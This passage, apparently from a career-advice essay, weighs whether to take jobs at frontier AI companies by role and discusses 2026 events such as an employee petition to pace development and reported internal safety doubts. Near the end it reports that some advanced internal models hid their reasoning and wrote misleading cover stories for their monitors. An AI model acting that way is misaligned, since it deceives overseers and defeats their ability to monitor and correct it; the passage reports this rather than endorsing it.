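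As precautions, 80,000 Hours suggests keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company and being financially ready to quit. It also warns about "golden handcuffs", meaning pay that rewards people for staying and makes it hard to leave when they think they should.

### Model builders and interpretability researchers

The break-even calculation gives very different answers for different jobs at an AI company. Someone who improves pretraining probably speeds the company up a lot and does little directly for alignment, so the case for taking the job rests almost entirely on trusting the company. Joseph's questions about governance are the right ones for that person, and recent events have made them harder to answer. 80,000 Hours cited a scorecard in 2024 that ranked Anthropic above OpenAI on avoiding extreme risks. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't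 rule out that Astra had a critical level of ability, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as something of a role reversal. A recruit who picks a company for its caution may later find that another company is more cautious.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that post-training work was less likely to hasten transformative AI. That advice is out of date, because reinforcement learning, which is done after pretraining, is now one of the main techniques for improving models' abilities. A post-training engineer who works on alignment may still reduce risk on balance, but can no longer assume that the job does little to accelerate AI.

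Interpretability researchers have an easier decision. There is no public evidence that their work has made a frontier model much more capable, so doing it at a lab probably causes little harm, even if Rogero is right that this could change as the field improves. Their choice depends mostly on what they want to study. Finding out why a particular commercial model misbehaves requires working at the company or being embedded there as an evaluator, but researchers who want to know how language models work in general can go to a university or to Goodfire, though Goodfire also has commercial interests.

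They should also ask whether the job will stay the same. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles, and safety researchers, such as those on Perez's team, sometimes do urgent work on a launch. Shah says his team now needs people who can put known safety measures into Gemini more than people who want to write papers. That is probably good for safety, but it might disappoint a researcher who joined mainly to study networks.

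### How 2026 changed the argument

Until 2026, people outside the companies made most of the public case for slowing down AI development. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the means to slow development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI supported the idea, saying that at some point the world may need to pace AI development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). But Axios found that no company felt able to slow down alone (2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

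The petition weakens the claim that working at these companies makes people complacent, but signing it didn't require anyone to leave. Critics could fairly say that the 1,200 signers were still working on technology whose development they think may need to slow down.

In September Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. On 24 November Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that some models were hard, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading cover stories for their monitors.

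Some of Mills' sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, or no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

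The article doesn't show how common these doubts are. It gives no figures and covers nobody at Google DeepMind. Its sources are anonymous, some of those who described the debates don't work at either company, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist. But its account is consistent with what the companies have published about their models becoming harder to monitor, so the doubts have a basis besides what the sources said.

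Rogero expected companies to keep the important facts to senior staff, and thought that a whistleblower would get only one chance and might lack evidence clear enough to persuade the public. These insiders spoke anonymously and as a group, which protected them better than a single public resignation would have. Politicians noticed quickly. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (2026). Six days after the article appeared, Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, though he had been calling for a slower pace since September and the article may not have influenced the decision.

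Rogero's prediction that Anthropic couldn't heed its alignment researchers for long has been tested for only six weeks so far. He will look too pessimistic if the company extends the delay in January because its safety work isn't ready, but his case will be much stronger if it resumes on schedule with the same problems unsolved.

Some of Mills' sources want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would make it harder to decide whether to join. Outsiders couldn't study those models even through a chat window, so the argument for joining to get access would be much stronger. But the companies could also use the models to speed up their own research, and people who joined for access would be helping with that too.
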